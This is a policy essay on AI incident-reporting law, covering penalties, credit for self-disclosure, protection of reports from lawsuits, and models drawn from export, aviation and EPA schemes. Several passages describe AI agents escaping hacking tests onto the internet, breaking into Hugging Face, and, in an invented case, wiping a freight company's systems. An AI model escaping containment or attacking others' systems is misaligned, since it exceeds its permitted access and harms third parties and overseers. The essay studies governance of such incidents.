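A developer may fear an order to stop using a model more than any of these fines. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Commerce has already used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Developers certainly fear this sanction, but it is ill suited to bargaining, because an official who believed that a model was about to cause a catastrophe should not promise to leave it running.

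### Which laws reward a report?

The three state laws tie fines to the severity of the violation, and none lists self-reporting or cooperation as a reason to lower them. An attorney general could reasonably treat reporting a week late as less serious than never reporting, but the developer would have to guess how much this would lower the fine. Good faith appears in the New York and Illinois laws only as a defence for a company accused of making a misleading statement. The FRONTIER Act gives it a similarly narrow role.

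The AI Incident Reporting Act goes a little further. When the Commerce Secretary sets a fine, the bill requires the Secretary to consider "any good faith effort to comply", along with other factors such as the gravity of the violation and the company's history. A developer that reports late could rely on this provision. However, each report must give the date the developer discovered the behaviour, and the Secretary may use the report to enforce the reporting duty. A late reporter would therefore have to provide proof that it was late, while its good faith would be only one of several factors in setting the fine.

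When national authorities fine companies under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, they must consider whether the company itself told them of the infringement. Article 101, under which the Commission fines developers of general-purpose models, has no such requirement. It requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. The Commission could probably still give credit for a report as a matter of proportionality, but developers have no assurance that it would.

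China has the most explicit rules. Under its Administrative Penalty Law, authorities "shall" reduce the penalty for a party that confesses to a violation the authorities did not know about. Under separate measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, officials may excuse a company or reduce its penalty if it took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported promptly. Concealment that leads to serious harm carries heavier punishment. As written, these rules are close to a disclosure bargain, but the incident measures cover damage to networks, systems or data, so a worrying laboratory result would often fall outside them. A company would also have to trust Chinese courts to hold the authorities to the word "shall", and few foreign lawyers would count on that.

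### Commerce's record with exporters

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, already offers leniency to companies that report their own violations. Both House bills would send AI incident reports to Commerce, so its treatment of exporters gives some indication of how it might treat AI developers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) gives significant weight to a violator's cooperation "in disclosing the violation", which the underlying statute names as a mitigating factor. The bureau also counts a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Before that change, a company that kept quiet only lost the chance of a reduced fine. Now it also risks a higher fine if the violation is discovered, while the change does not raise the fine for companies that disclose.

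A company can bundle a quarter's minor violations into one short report, and the bureau generally answers within 60 days with a warning letter or no action. Serious violations require a full account and lead to an investigation. AI regulators could easily copy most of this, since they too will have to separate a few alarming reports from many trivial ones.

For a long time, reporting was a fairly safe choice. Winston & Strawn's *New Export Control Enforcement Guidance from BIS* (2016) describes guidance in which the bureau said that less than 3% of self-disclosures had historically led to a civil penalty. Many of the disclosed violations were probably minor, so a company with a serious violation could not assume that its risk was 3%. Still, its lawyers could see from the record that most of those who came forward paid no penalty.

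Recent cases in sensitive fields are less reassuring. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes a settlement with Exyte, which reported its own violations and paid $1.5 million against a statutory maximum of more than $5 million. The real discount was probably smaller than the roughly 70% these figures imply, because companies rarely pay the maximum. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke concludes that BIS will fine companies that report themselves if the case touches a major policy concern such as semiconductors. The firm warns that companies may start to handle violations internally if the government becomes harsher towards those that disclose.

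Dangerous AI would be a major policy concern, so a frontier developer should compare itself with Exyte rather than with the 97% of exporters who paid nothing.

### Policies can change overnight

An authority can promise leniency in a policy, a signed agreement or a statute. A policy is the easiest of these to issue and withdraw. For example, until 2024 the export bureau's guidelines set percentage ranges for some penalty reductions, such as up to 25% for a first violation. They also capped the penalty for an ordinary violation that a company had disclosed, and on a $100 million transaction the cap was $125,000.

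The bureau removed both the caps and the ranges in a rule that took effect the day it was published. The legal maximum for a violation was then the greater of $364,992 or twice the value of the transaction. For the same $100 million sale, that was $200 million, or 1,600 times the old cap. The bureau did not intend to impose penalties near that maximum in ordinary cases. But a company that weighed a confession on Friday and filed it on Monday would have based its decision on the old caps and ranges.

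The bureau had reasonable grounds for the change. The old cap was too low to deter anyone making a large sale, and the percentages led companies to expect reductions that other facts in the case did not justify. The bureau also argued that no schedule could cover every combination of circumstances. That argument is stronger for AI, because nobody has much experience with these cases yet.

A change of policy can also help companies. The Justice Department's national security lawyers used to start from a non-prosecution agreement with no criminal fine for a company that reported itself and met their other conditions. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* explains that the department-wide policy of March 2026 moved the starting point to no prosecution. The next administration could reverse that change just as easily.

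Signed agreements are firmer. In 2003 the Justice Department signed an agreement promising leniency to Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company that had reported a cartel. The department revoked the agreement the next year and later indicted the company, arguing that Stolt-Nielsen had not left the cartel promptly. A federal judge dismissed the indictment in 2007 because the company had complied with the agreement. Courts will therefore sometimes enforce such a promise, but it took Stolt-Nielsen more than three years to get that ruling. The company also had a contract, which a developer deciding whether to file its first report would not have.

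A statute is better for the developer because officials cannot rewrite it and a court can apply it directly, but it is also less flexible. If Congress guaranteed a 75% reduction in penalties to any developer that reported before an authority found out, even a company that had been reckless for months would qualify unless the law made an exception. A sensible compromise would set a minimum reduction by law, exclude a few cases such as false reports, and let officials be more generous.

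A regulator's discretion becomes more credible as its record grows, and the exporters' 3% figure came from years of cases. An AI regulator would start with no record, and only a handful of companies would file serious reports, so it might take a decade before a developer could tell from past decisions how the regulator usually acts. That is a strong reason to put the first promises of leniency in law.

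The European Commission might be able to offer credible leniency without new legislation. In its notice on cartel leniency, the Commission acknowledges that companies may legitimately rely on the notice's terms when they confess, which makes it hard for the Commission to go back on them. It has not issued a similar notice on AI incidents, but one would give developers a firmer assurance than an American policy statement.

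### When several authorities can act

A promise of leniency from one authority does not stop others from imposing penalties. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes a foreign company that disclosed violations involving exports to a restricted party in China, cooperated fully and fixed its procedures. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, but the export bureau imposed a $36 million penalty in a parallel case.

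The company may still have been better off, since prosecution could have been worse. But these were two departments of the same government dealing with related conduct, and a developer would face more offices with less reason to coordinate. The offer from the export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is equally narrow. It gives credit for self-disclosure only when the bureau is considering its own administrative action, and only if the report arrives before the government has learned of the matter.

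State law adds to the problem because the duties in the New York and Illinois laws apply on top of duties under other law, so a developer that satisfies one state gets no protection from another. New York will accept compliance with a designated federal reporting standard, but the developer must then send the state a copy of each federal report. This reduces paperwork, but it also gives the state any admissions the developer made to the federal authority.

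The FRONTIER Act would make this worse in one respect, because it would let more state attorneys general sue. Only those of California, New York and Illinois can sue under the present state laws. Under the bill, any of the 50 state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports that developers send to Commerce, and could then sue for the federal penalty. The bill would also override state rules on incident reporting, though, so developers would probably face one reporting law instead of three.

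Even a report filed on time may reveal that the developer broke another rule. The FRONTIER Act also penalises large developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. If OpenAI's framework had promised to keep hacking tests off the internet, and this protection had failed throughout the 46 days between 26 May and 11 July, a timely report could still have exposed the company to a claim for $46 million.

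Under the bill, a state must normally notify the federal government before it sues. If the US Attorney General sues, no state may start its own case over the same violations while the federal case is pending, and courts must pause any that states have already begun. The pause ends if the court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

If the US Attorney General decides not to sue, a state must still give notice, but nothing in these rules stops it from suing. Federal officials who wanted to protect a cooperative developer would therefore do better to sue it and agree a small penalty than to leave it alone. Even that might not protect the developer, because the bill doesn't say whether a state could bring a new case after the federal one had ended.

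Many small risks of a lawsuit can add up to a large one. Suppose ten state attorneys general opt in, and each has a 5% chance of suing a developer that federal officials have forgiven. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one lawsuit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For a report that came 30 days late, with a maximum penalty of $30 million, the developer's expected cost could be as high as $12 million, even with no federal penalty. With 50 states, the chance of a lawsuit would be about 92%. But attorneys general often bring cases together, so their decisions would not be independent, and the developer might face either no lawsuits or a large group of states.

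Of these texts, only the AI Incident Reporting Act addresses the problem directly, by barring federal, state and local governments from using information in a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still punish the developer for breaking the reporting duty, act on evidence they found independently, and use the report to prevent a danger to the public. Even so, a developer could file a report without worrying that 50 other offices would use it to build cases against the developer. Lawmakers could combine this rule with the FRONTIER Act's system by adding that a written federal promise of leniency binds every state that opts in.

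No American law can bind the European Commission. A promise of leniency from the US government would not have prevented the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI. European data protection authorities can also fine a developer up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if personal information leaks. A developer that sells its models worldwide can at best get a reliable promise from its home government, and has to accept the risk of penalties when it reports to other authorities.

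### Who could understand the report?

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation know more about dangerous models than any other public bodies, but they have no power to punish a developer for hiding something, so they cannot offer leniency. Their staff could, however, tell whether a report on an escaped agent left out important information.

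Prosecutors and attorneys general can hire experts, but they usually do so after deciding that a case deserves the money. That is too late for an early report of strange network traffic, because someone must assess the same day whether it matters.

California sends its reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The office has begun recruiting, and one of Ziosi's co-authors on *Trust but Verify* now works there. New York has set up an AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and already receives reports of cyberattacks from the companies it supervises. Large developers will pay the AI office's running costs, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert on Wiley's website, notes that the office can also write rules. Illinois will also charge large developers for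 its emergency agency's work. Steady funding should help New York and Illinois hire specialists, though neither state can easily match what frontier developers pay.

The EU AI Office best combines the two. It employs technical staff, and the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Commerce could also combine them if the officials who received reports could call on the testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Incident Reporting Act would add the powers to question witnesses under oath and subpoena records, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. An authority with those powers could check whether a confession was complete before giving credit for it.

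| Authority | Maximum penalty | Written credit for reporting or good faith | Does its promise bind others? | Can it judge a technical report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 per felony, or twice the gain or loss | Yes, in a policy | No | With hired experts |
| FTC | About $53,000 per violation, usually after breach of an order or rule | No general programme for large companies | No | To some extent |
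| SEC, for misleading investors | About $1.2 million per violation in the gravest cases, or the company's gain | Yes, in a policy | No | With hired experts |
| Commerce, export violations | $364,992 in 2024, or twice the transaction | Yes, but the amount is discretionary | No | Yes, for exports |
| Commerce, AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | $2 million a day | Good faith is one factor | Others could not use the report | Yes, with its own testers |
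| Commerce and the Attorney General, FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | No | No; states that opt in could sue | Yes, with Commerce's testers |
| California | $1 million per violation | No | No | Still recruiting |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | No | No | New office, not yet tried |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | No | No | Not yet tried |
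| European Commission and AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Not in the article on these fines | No | Yes |
| China's cyberspace authorities | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases | Yes, in law and in the reporting measures | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | Nothing to reduce | No | Yes |

The SEC's 2001 policy lists self-reporting among the factors the agency considers. But Arlen has evidence that companies that reported their own accounting errors were more likely to be punished, which suggests that such a policy may be little assurance of leniency.

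### Should the same office receive reports and punish?

If a developer reports to an authority that can fine it, its lawyers will remove details that the law does not require, and those details may be the ones that would help other developers. American aviation deals with this problem by having pilots send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes their names before sharing what it learns.

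Anonymous reporting would do little to protect a frontier developer, because only a few companies could have written a report about thousands of agents taking a hacking test. An enforcement office would soon guess which one did. Keeping the report from that office would require a rule about who may read it.

Present laws only partly separate receiving reports from enforcement. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the state's attorney general can sue. But according to Counsel Stack's text of SB 53, the office may pass a report to other state agencies. It must first consider risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, but need not consider the risk that developers will stop being candid. New York's office "shall consider" passing reports to the attorney general, which comes close to an instruction. Illinois does not separate the two jobs, because developers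 must report to both the attorney general and the emergency agency. It also pays the fines into a fund in the attorney general's name, which may give that office a reason not to forgive them.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar contradiction. It requires the Under Secretary who receives the reports to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, but also lets every state attorney general who opts in receive a copy.

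Completely separating the office that receives reports from the one that punishes developers would make cooperation credit hard to give. The first office would have no penalties to reduce, and a prosecutor who never learned that a company came forward would have no reason to treat it leniently. The Justice Department generally gives no credit to a company that disclosed only to a regulator. The AI Incident Reporting Act avoids this problem by having the Commerce Secretary both receive reports and set the fines, so the Secretary could accept a late report and waive the penalty for lateness. But the developer would then be reporting to the department that could fine it $2 million a day.

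A technical office could read the report and give the developer a dated certificate stating what kind of event the developer had disclosed. The law would set the minimum reduction in penalty that the certificate earned, and every enforcement office, including those of the states, would have to honour it. Prosecutors would see the certificate but not the report, unless they had independent evidence that the developer had lied or left out something important. A court, not the prosecutors, should decide whether that evidence was good enough to let them see the report.

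## Could reports be protected from lawsuits without harming victims?

Private plaintiffs could still obtain a report that was kept from prosecutors. Victims who sue can demand the developer's copy during discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents. Lawmakers can block that demand, but victims then lose some of their best evidence.

### What a report gives a plaintiff

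A plaintiff can build much of a negligence case from the developer's own words in a report. The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require each report to describe the behaviour, any known safeguard failure, the suspected danger to the public and the date of discovery. The FRONTIER Act would make developers explain why an event counts as a critical safety incident, so a developer might have to write that it had lost control of its model.

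Suppose OpenAI had filed such a report in early June, after its team noticed agents reaching the internet. After other agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, the report would have proved that the company knew of the weakness by early June, and OpenAI would have had to explain what it did in the weeks between. Hugging Face's lawyers would also have known what to request in discovery, starting with every message about the package server since late May.

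A report can help a victim's lawsuit even before discovery begins. Federal judges dismiss complaints that don't allege enough facts to make a claim plausible, and a victim with only its own server logs may not know what the developer foresaw. A developer couldn't refuse to file a report because it might be incriminating, since companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination.

### Four levels of protection

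Confidentiality is the weakest protection. It bars officials from publishing the report and keeps journalists and competitors from getting it through a public-records request, but a court can still order the developer to give it to a plaintiff.

Privilege lets the developer refuse to hand over the report, as it can refuse to hand over confidential letters to its lawyers. It covers the document but not the facts, so if an engineer told a company lawyer that an agent had escaped, a plaintiff can't demand the lawyer's note but can ask the engineer under oath whether an agent escaped. Ordinary privilege also depends on secrecy, so a developer that chooses to share the document may lose the privilege.

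Use protection keeps the report out of evidence even if the plaintiff already has a copy. A developer could therefore send the report to rivals as a warning without making it usable in court. Privilege is stronger in one respect, because use protection alone would still let a plaintiff read the report and use it to find other evidence. Lawmakers can close this gap by also barring discovery of the report.

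Immunity goes furthest, because the court dismisses the claim however good the victim's evidence is.

### What the AI Incident Reporting Act would protect

Section 2(d) of the AI Incident Reporting Act combines the first three levels but does not grant immunity. It would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to set up procedures for protecting sensitive information. It would also exempt reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local laws that require the disclosure of records. But the Secretary would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about any report of imminent or ongoing serious harm, and the bill does not say what they may repeat in public.

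The next clause provides that filing a report does not waive any existing privilege. Without it, a developer that sent the Secretary its lawyers' analysis of an escape might have to give the same analysis to a plaintiff.

The main protection is that a report "may not be received in evidence, subjected to discovery, or otherwise used" in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. The same protection covers drafts, emails and other material that the developer created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report.

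The wording protects only the developer. A prosecutor could apparently use the report against an executive or engineer, and a victim could use it in a suit against the supplier of a faulty package server. Employees who draft a report would therefore have less protection than their employer, and some might write less candidly.

A separate clause bars regulatory use of the reports, which would stop other offices from using a report to build a case. The Secretary may share reports with other federal agencies, including those in intelligence and law enforcement, but the restrictions bind every agency that receives one.

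The exceptions let agencies use a report to prevent a danger to the public, which could affect a planned launch. They also let the Secretary use it to enforce the reporting duty. A person can still be liable for the underlying event if a plaintiff or prosecutor can prove it with information "obtained independently of the report".

That last phrase, "otherwise used", could cause trouble. Suppose a victim reads a leaked report and then asks for the log of a particular agent on a particular day. The developer could argue that the victim only knew to ask because of the report. The victim could reply that the log already existed and would have come out in ordinary discovery. The victim has the better argument, but the phrase gives the developer a basis for contesting the request.

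Oliver North testified to Congress about the Iran-Contra affair under a promise that prosecutors would not use his testimony. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because that testimony might have influenced the witnesses against him. If courts read the AI bill's protection that broadly, one leaked report could damage a case otherwise built on independent evidence.

Read literally, the bill might also prevent prosecutors from charging a developer for lying in a report. Lying to a federal agency is normally a crime, but a prosecutor must show the court the false statement, and the bill's bar on using reports as evidence covers criminal cases. The Secretary could still fine the developer for breaking the reporting rules. Congress could fix this with a single sentence, but LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed no amendments in July.

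### Reports under other laws

| Law or bill | Public-records requests | Lawsuits by victims | Action by regulators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Exempt | No protection | The state may pass reports to other agencies |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No express exemption for incident reports | No protection | State attorneys general that opt in receive reports and can sue |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Exempt | No discovery or use against the developer that filed | Barred, except to enforce the reporting duty or prevent danger |
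| Federal cyber-incident law | Exempt | No discovery or use in any proceeding | Barred if the information came only from the report, unless the regulator accepts such reports in place of its own |
| Federal patient-safety law | Exempt | No discovery or use, apart from some criminal cases | Barred, including in disciplinary cases against the provider |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act offer little more than confidentiality. The FRONTIER Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, limits which officials may read reports, but its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers only verification organizations' assessments, not incident reports. Officials could still withhold trade secrets under FOIA's general exemptions. Copies held by state attorneys general would fall under each state's records law, and the bill does not exempt them.

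Developers cannot rely on judges to create a privilege for their reports if legislation omits one. An older federal law on how hospitals review their doctors' work did not protect the review records, and some courts treated the omission as a decision by Congress to reject such protection (The Federal Lawyer, 2013).

Congress could still add a clause to the FRONTIER Act. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee session that would also consider new rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But time is short. None of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

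#### Cyber incidents

The AI Incident Reporting Act closely resembles the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, whose protections appear in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. The cyber law is clearer in two places. It expressly leaves plaintiffs free to seek any record that the company did not create solely for the report, which would settle most of the argument over the agent's log. It also lets agencies use what they learn from reports to write security rules. The AI bill has no such provision, so a developer might object if the Secretary used its report to justify stricter rules for the whole industry.

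The cyber law provides a narrow immunity. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report that meets the law's requirements, but a customer whose data leaked can still sue over the leak.

A company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim, though its own security may have been poor, whereas a developer whose agents broke into another business is the source of the attack. Copying the cyber rules for AI would therefore give such developers a protection that Congress designed mainly for victims.

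#### Patient safety

Hospitals are a better match, because a hospital that reports a medical error may have caused the injury. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals and other providers share information about errors with patient safety organizations. *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*, from the federal health department (HHS), says the purpose is to encourage the reporting and analysis of errors. Participation is voluntary, according to the Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008).

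Under the U.S. Code, the privilege covers reports and the analysis behind them, including studies of an error's root cause. Plaintiffs can't obtain this material or use it in court. But the patient's medical record and any other original records stay available, even if the hospital sends copies to a patient safety organization. A criminal court can admit protected material after a judge reads it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

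Some hospitals have tried to extend the privilege to ordinary records. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court refused to let one withhold incident reports that state law already required it to keep. The case shows why lawmakers need to separate protected analysis from ordinary records before anyone sues.

An injured patient can usually rely on the medical record because hospitals have to keep one. Neither House bill would require a developer to keep its agents' logs. Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but a developer that sees an agent escape without hurting anyone may not expect one. If it deletes its logs every month, the protected report could become the only good account of what happened.

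### The RISE Act's different bargain

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on 12 June 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would give developers immunity in return for publishing information about a model before release, but would not require them to report any particular incident to the government.

The immunity would cover errors that an AI product makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a specification of how it intends the model to behave and a model card describing the model's training data, test results, intended uses and limits. The developer could remove trade secrets from the specification only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation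 of the product's known limitations and failures.

The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or non-professional use. A developer would also have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure. If it missed that deadline, it would lose immunity for later harm that the omission caused.

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its medical model sometimes misreads a dose. It has until 31 March to publish the problem. A patient harmed on 15 April because the developer had stayed silent could sue. A patient harmed on 20 March could sue only if the developer had been reckless, and would otherwise have to seek compensation from the doctor.

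This gives developers a strong reason to publish faults in products that could attract many lawsuits. The bill would not cover the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face was not the client of a professional using OpenAI's models. Nor would it encourage developers to disclose faults in unreleased prototypes, for which they have no immunity to lose. As of December 2025, the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse with the House bills in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

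### A victim goes to court

In an invented case, a developer's agents escape from a test and wipe a freight company's booking system, which costs the company $20 million. Six weeks earlier, an engineer saw an agent escape by the same route and messaged a manager, but the tests continued. The developer reports both escapes to an authority. The freight company learns whose agents were responsible and sues for negligence.

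| Protection for the reports | Can the freight company obtain them? | How could it prove that the developer knew of the weakness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes, in discovery or perhaps by a public-records request | The reports, the engineer's message, the agents' logs and testimony |
| Confidentiality | Yes, in discovery | The same evidence |
| Privilege | No, unless the developer gives up the privilege | The message, the logs and testimony |
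| Use protection, with a bar on discovery | No, and a leaked copy is not evidence | The message, the logs and testimony, though the developer may dispute anything found through a leak |
| Immunity | It has no use for them | It doesn't matter, because the court dismisses the claim |

Under privilege or use protection, the freight company still has a strong case as long as the message survives. If the engineer had told the manager in person instead, the company would depend on what the two of them remembered under oath. It could use its own server logs to prove the attack and the loss, but not what the developer knew six weeks earlier.

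The cost of losing the reports depends on how much they add to the other evidence. If the freight company had an 80% chance of winning with them and a 60% chance without, losing them would reduce the expected value of its claim from $16 million to $12 million, ignoring legal costs. That $4 million loss is significant, but immunity would cost the company the whole $16 million.

### The case against strong protection

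Protecting reports from lawsuits might also harm people other than the victims, because lower expected damages give developers less reason to be careful. In the freight example, a $14 million precaution certain to prevent the attack would have been worth buying if expected damages were $16 million, but not if they were $12 million. The effect would be smaller if developers worried mostly about regulators or losing customers.

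Strong protection could also let developers hide facts. Material that exists only to prepare a report is protected, so a developer's lawyers might tell staff to record every awkward finding in a draft report. The "sole purpose" test limits this, since an engineer's ordinary message or an automatic log would not qualify. But the most useful account of an incident is often the investigation written afterwards, and a developer could arrange for its only purpose to be preparing the report.

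Insurance could make reports harder to protect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by insurers and researchers, recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A developer that used a single investigation for both its insurer and the government would fail the sole-purpose test. It might then write two reports and put the candid parts in the protected one.

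Near misses pose the hardest problem because no victim needs the report when it is filed, but one may need it later. If an escape harms nobody but a later escape by the same route causes harm, the report of the first becomes the best evidence that the developer had been warned. Protecting that report would let the developer benefit twice, by getting credit for reporting the near miss and then by keeping the report out of court.

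### What victims could keep

The main reply is that victims may have no case if the developer stays silent. Suppose the freight company could not identify the attacker on its own, so its claim is worth nothing unless the developer reports and the company hears about it. With use protection, the developer always reports, and the claim is worth $12 million. Without protection, the claim is worth $16 million when the developer reports, so it averages $8 million if the developer would report half the time. The freight company is better off with use protection whenever an unprotected developer would report less than 75% of the time.

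This argument fails if nobody tells the victim who attacked it. The AI Incident Reporting Act does not require anyone to notify victims, so the Secretary could know who had attacked the freight company while the company was still trying to find out. State breach-notification laws would not solve this, because they generally require the business that held the data to give notice, and here that business is the victim.

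Lawmakers could require the developer to send the victim a short notice identifying the affected systems, the dates and the model responsible, with none of the report's analysis. The victim could use the notice in court. This would restore some of the legal risk that use protection removed, so lawmakers would need to set a substantial penalty for not sending it. Findings from tests with no victim would require no notice, and an authority is least likely to discover these by itself.

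Protection could also end if a developer knowingly files a false report. Late reports are harder to handle. The cyber law in the U.S. Code gives even a company that never reported the same protection for what it supplies when the agency asks. That encourages cooperation but gives the company little reason to come forward first. Removing protection the day after a deadline would be too harsh, because it would give a late developer a new reason to stay silent. A fairer rule would protect late reports unless the authority or the victim had already found out.

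Another way to help victims is to make fault easier to prove. The AI LEAD Act, a separate bill in the U.S. Senate, would let courts infer that a product was defective from the circumstances of an accident, without proof of the specific defect. That could help an injured customer but probably not the freight company, because the inference concerns a defect that existed when the developer sold or distributed the product, and a model that escapes from a test may never have been sold or distributed.

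The best starting point is to combine the AI Incident Reporting Act's use protection with the cyber law's explicit access to other records. Developers would also have to preserve the logs and messages related to every event they report, starting when they first notice it. That would answer most of the objection about near misses, because a later victim could use those records, instead of the report, to prove that the developer had an earlier warning.

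Some evidence will disappear anyway. To cover such cases, lawmakers could adapt the exception in patient-safety law and let a judge read the report privately. If the victim could not reasonably get an important fact elsewhere, the judge could order the developer to admit that fact while keeping the rest of the report secret. Developers would be slightly less certain when they filed that a report would stay secret, but they could reduce the risk by keeping good records.

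## What do proposals for safe harbours and reporting credit offer?

Proposals for AI often borrow from two older American schemes, one for pilots and one for companies that break environmental law. Both offer leniency in return for reports, but they work quite differently.

### How pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, started a reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would be more candid with an outside agency, so NASA took over the reports in 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file reports.

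Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude. Within ten days, the pilot sends NASA a form describing the mistake. NASA's analysts may phone with questions. They date-stamp the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, return it and keep no copy. NASA can then add the account to a public database, with identifying details removed. If the FAA learns of the climb from radar records, it can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence once the pilot produces the strip.

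The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and it excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that shows a pilot is unfit to fly. It is unavailable to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

The system has received more than two million reports, and in recent years about 100,000 a year. One reason is that pilots risk almost nothing by reporting. The FAA doesn't learn from the report who made the mistake, so reporting doesn't make punishment more likely, and the strip is useful if the FAA finds out some other way. By the reasoning set out earlier for developers, even a small chance of detection then makes reporting worthwhile. A developer's report to a regulator, by contrast, usually reveals what the regulator didn't know.

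### How companies report to the EPA

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its audit policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. Its penalties usually have two parts. One recovers the money a company saved by breaking the law, and the other, the gravity-based part, reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the whole gravity-based part, and generally will not recommend criminal prosecution of the company, if the company meets nine conditions:

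- It found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for checking compliance.
- It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It came forward before the government or a private plaintiff was likely to find the violation anyway.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
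- It took steps to prevent a repeat.
- It had not had a similar violation at the same site within three years, or a pattern of them across the company within five.
- The violation did not cause serious harm, present an imminent and substantial danger, or break an existing order or agreement.
- It cooperated with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75% reduction in the gravity-based penalty. Suppose a factory saved $50,000 by putting off buying a filter, and the gravity-based penalty would be $200,000. The factory would pay $50,000 if the owner found the problem through an audit and reported it, $100,000 if an employee found it by chance and the factory reported it, and $250,000 if an inspector found it first.

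The extra credit for audits partly solves the problem Coors faced when Colorado fined it for what its own review had found. An AI authority could easily copy this part, for example by giving more credit to a developer that found an escape through its own monitoring than to one that heard about it from a victim. The second condition would be harder to copy. If lawmakers made hacking tests compulsory, the findings would earn no credit, and developers would have the least reason to be candid about the tests lawmakers considered most important. An AI version should probably drop that condition.

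Under a policy with a 21-day limit, OpenAI would have had until 21 June at the latest to report what its team noticed in late May, almost three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The escape to the internet might have qualified for full credit, because as far as is known it harmed nobody. The break-in probably would not have, since Hugging Face had already made it public. A rule like this gives the most credit to companies that report early, which is what an AI authority would want.

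The nearest AI equivalent of the company's savings is the profit from a launch that went ahead because the developer kept quiet. Recovering that profit would be fair, and it would encourage a developer to report before the launch. After the launch, it would discourage reporting, because the developer would have to hand over the profit.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of inspection encourages disclosure. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report violations under the EPA's disclosure policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. But the policy gives companies little protection from lawsuits, because it doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, and the EPA has opposed state laws that make environmental audits privileged.

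### A safe harbour for taking part

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for AI developers to report incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities, test results and safeguards to the government. Other developers and independent experts would also receive the risk information, but only the government would learn how a company had built its model.

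The proposals describe voluntary and compulsory schemes, which offer different rewards. In the voluntary scheme, developers receive shared information only if they contribute some themselves. Rivals may see certain damaging reports without the developer's name, though the government would still know which developer was involved. Developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith.

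The deposit is the most interesting of these because it creates a penalty where the law has none, but it would have to be very large. Suppose a developer deposits $50 million and gets $10 million back each year. If it hides dangerous model behaviour just after the first instalment, it has $40 million at stake, and with a 10% chance of detection its expected loss is $4 million. That would not persuade a developer to risk a $100 million launch by disclosing the behaviour.

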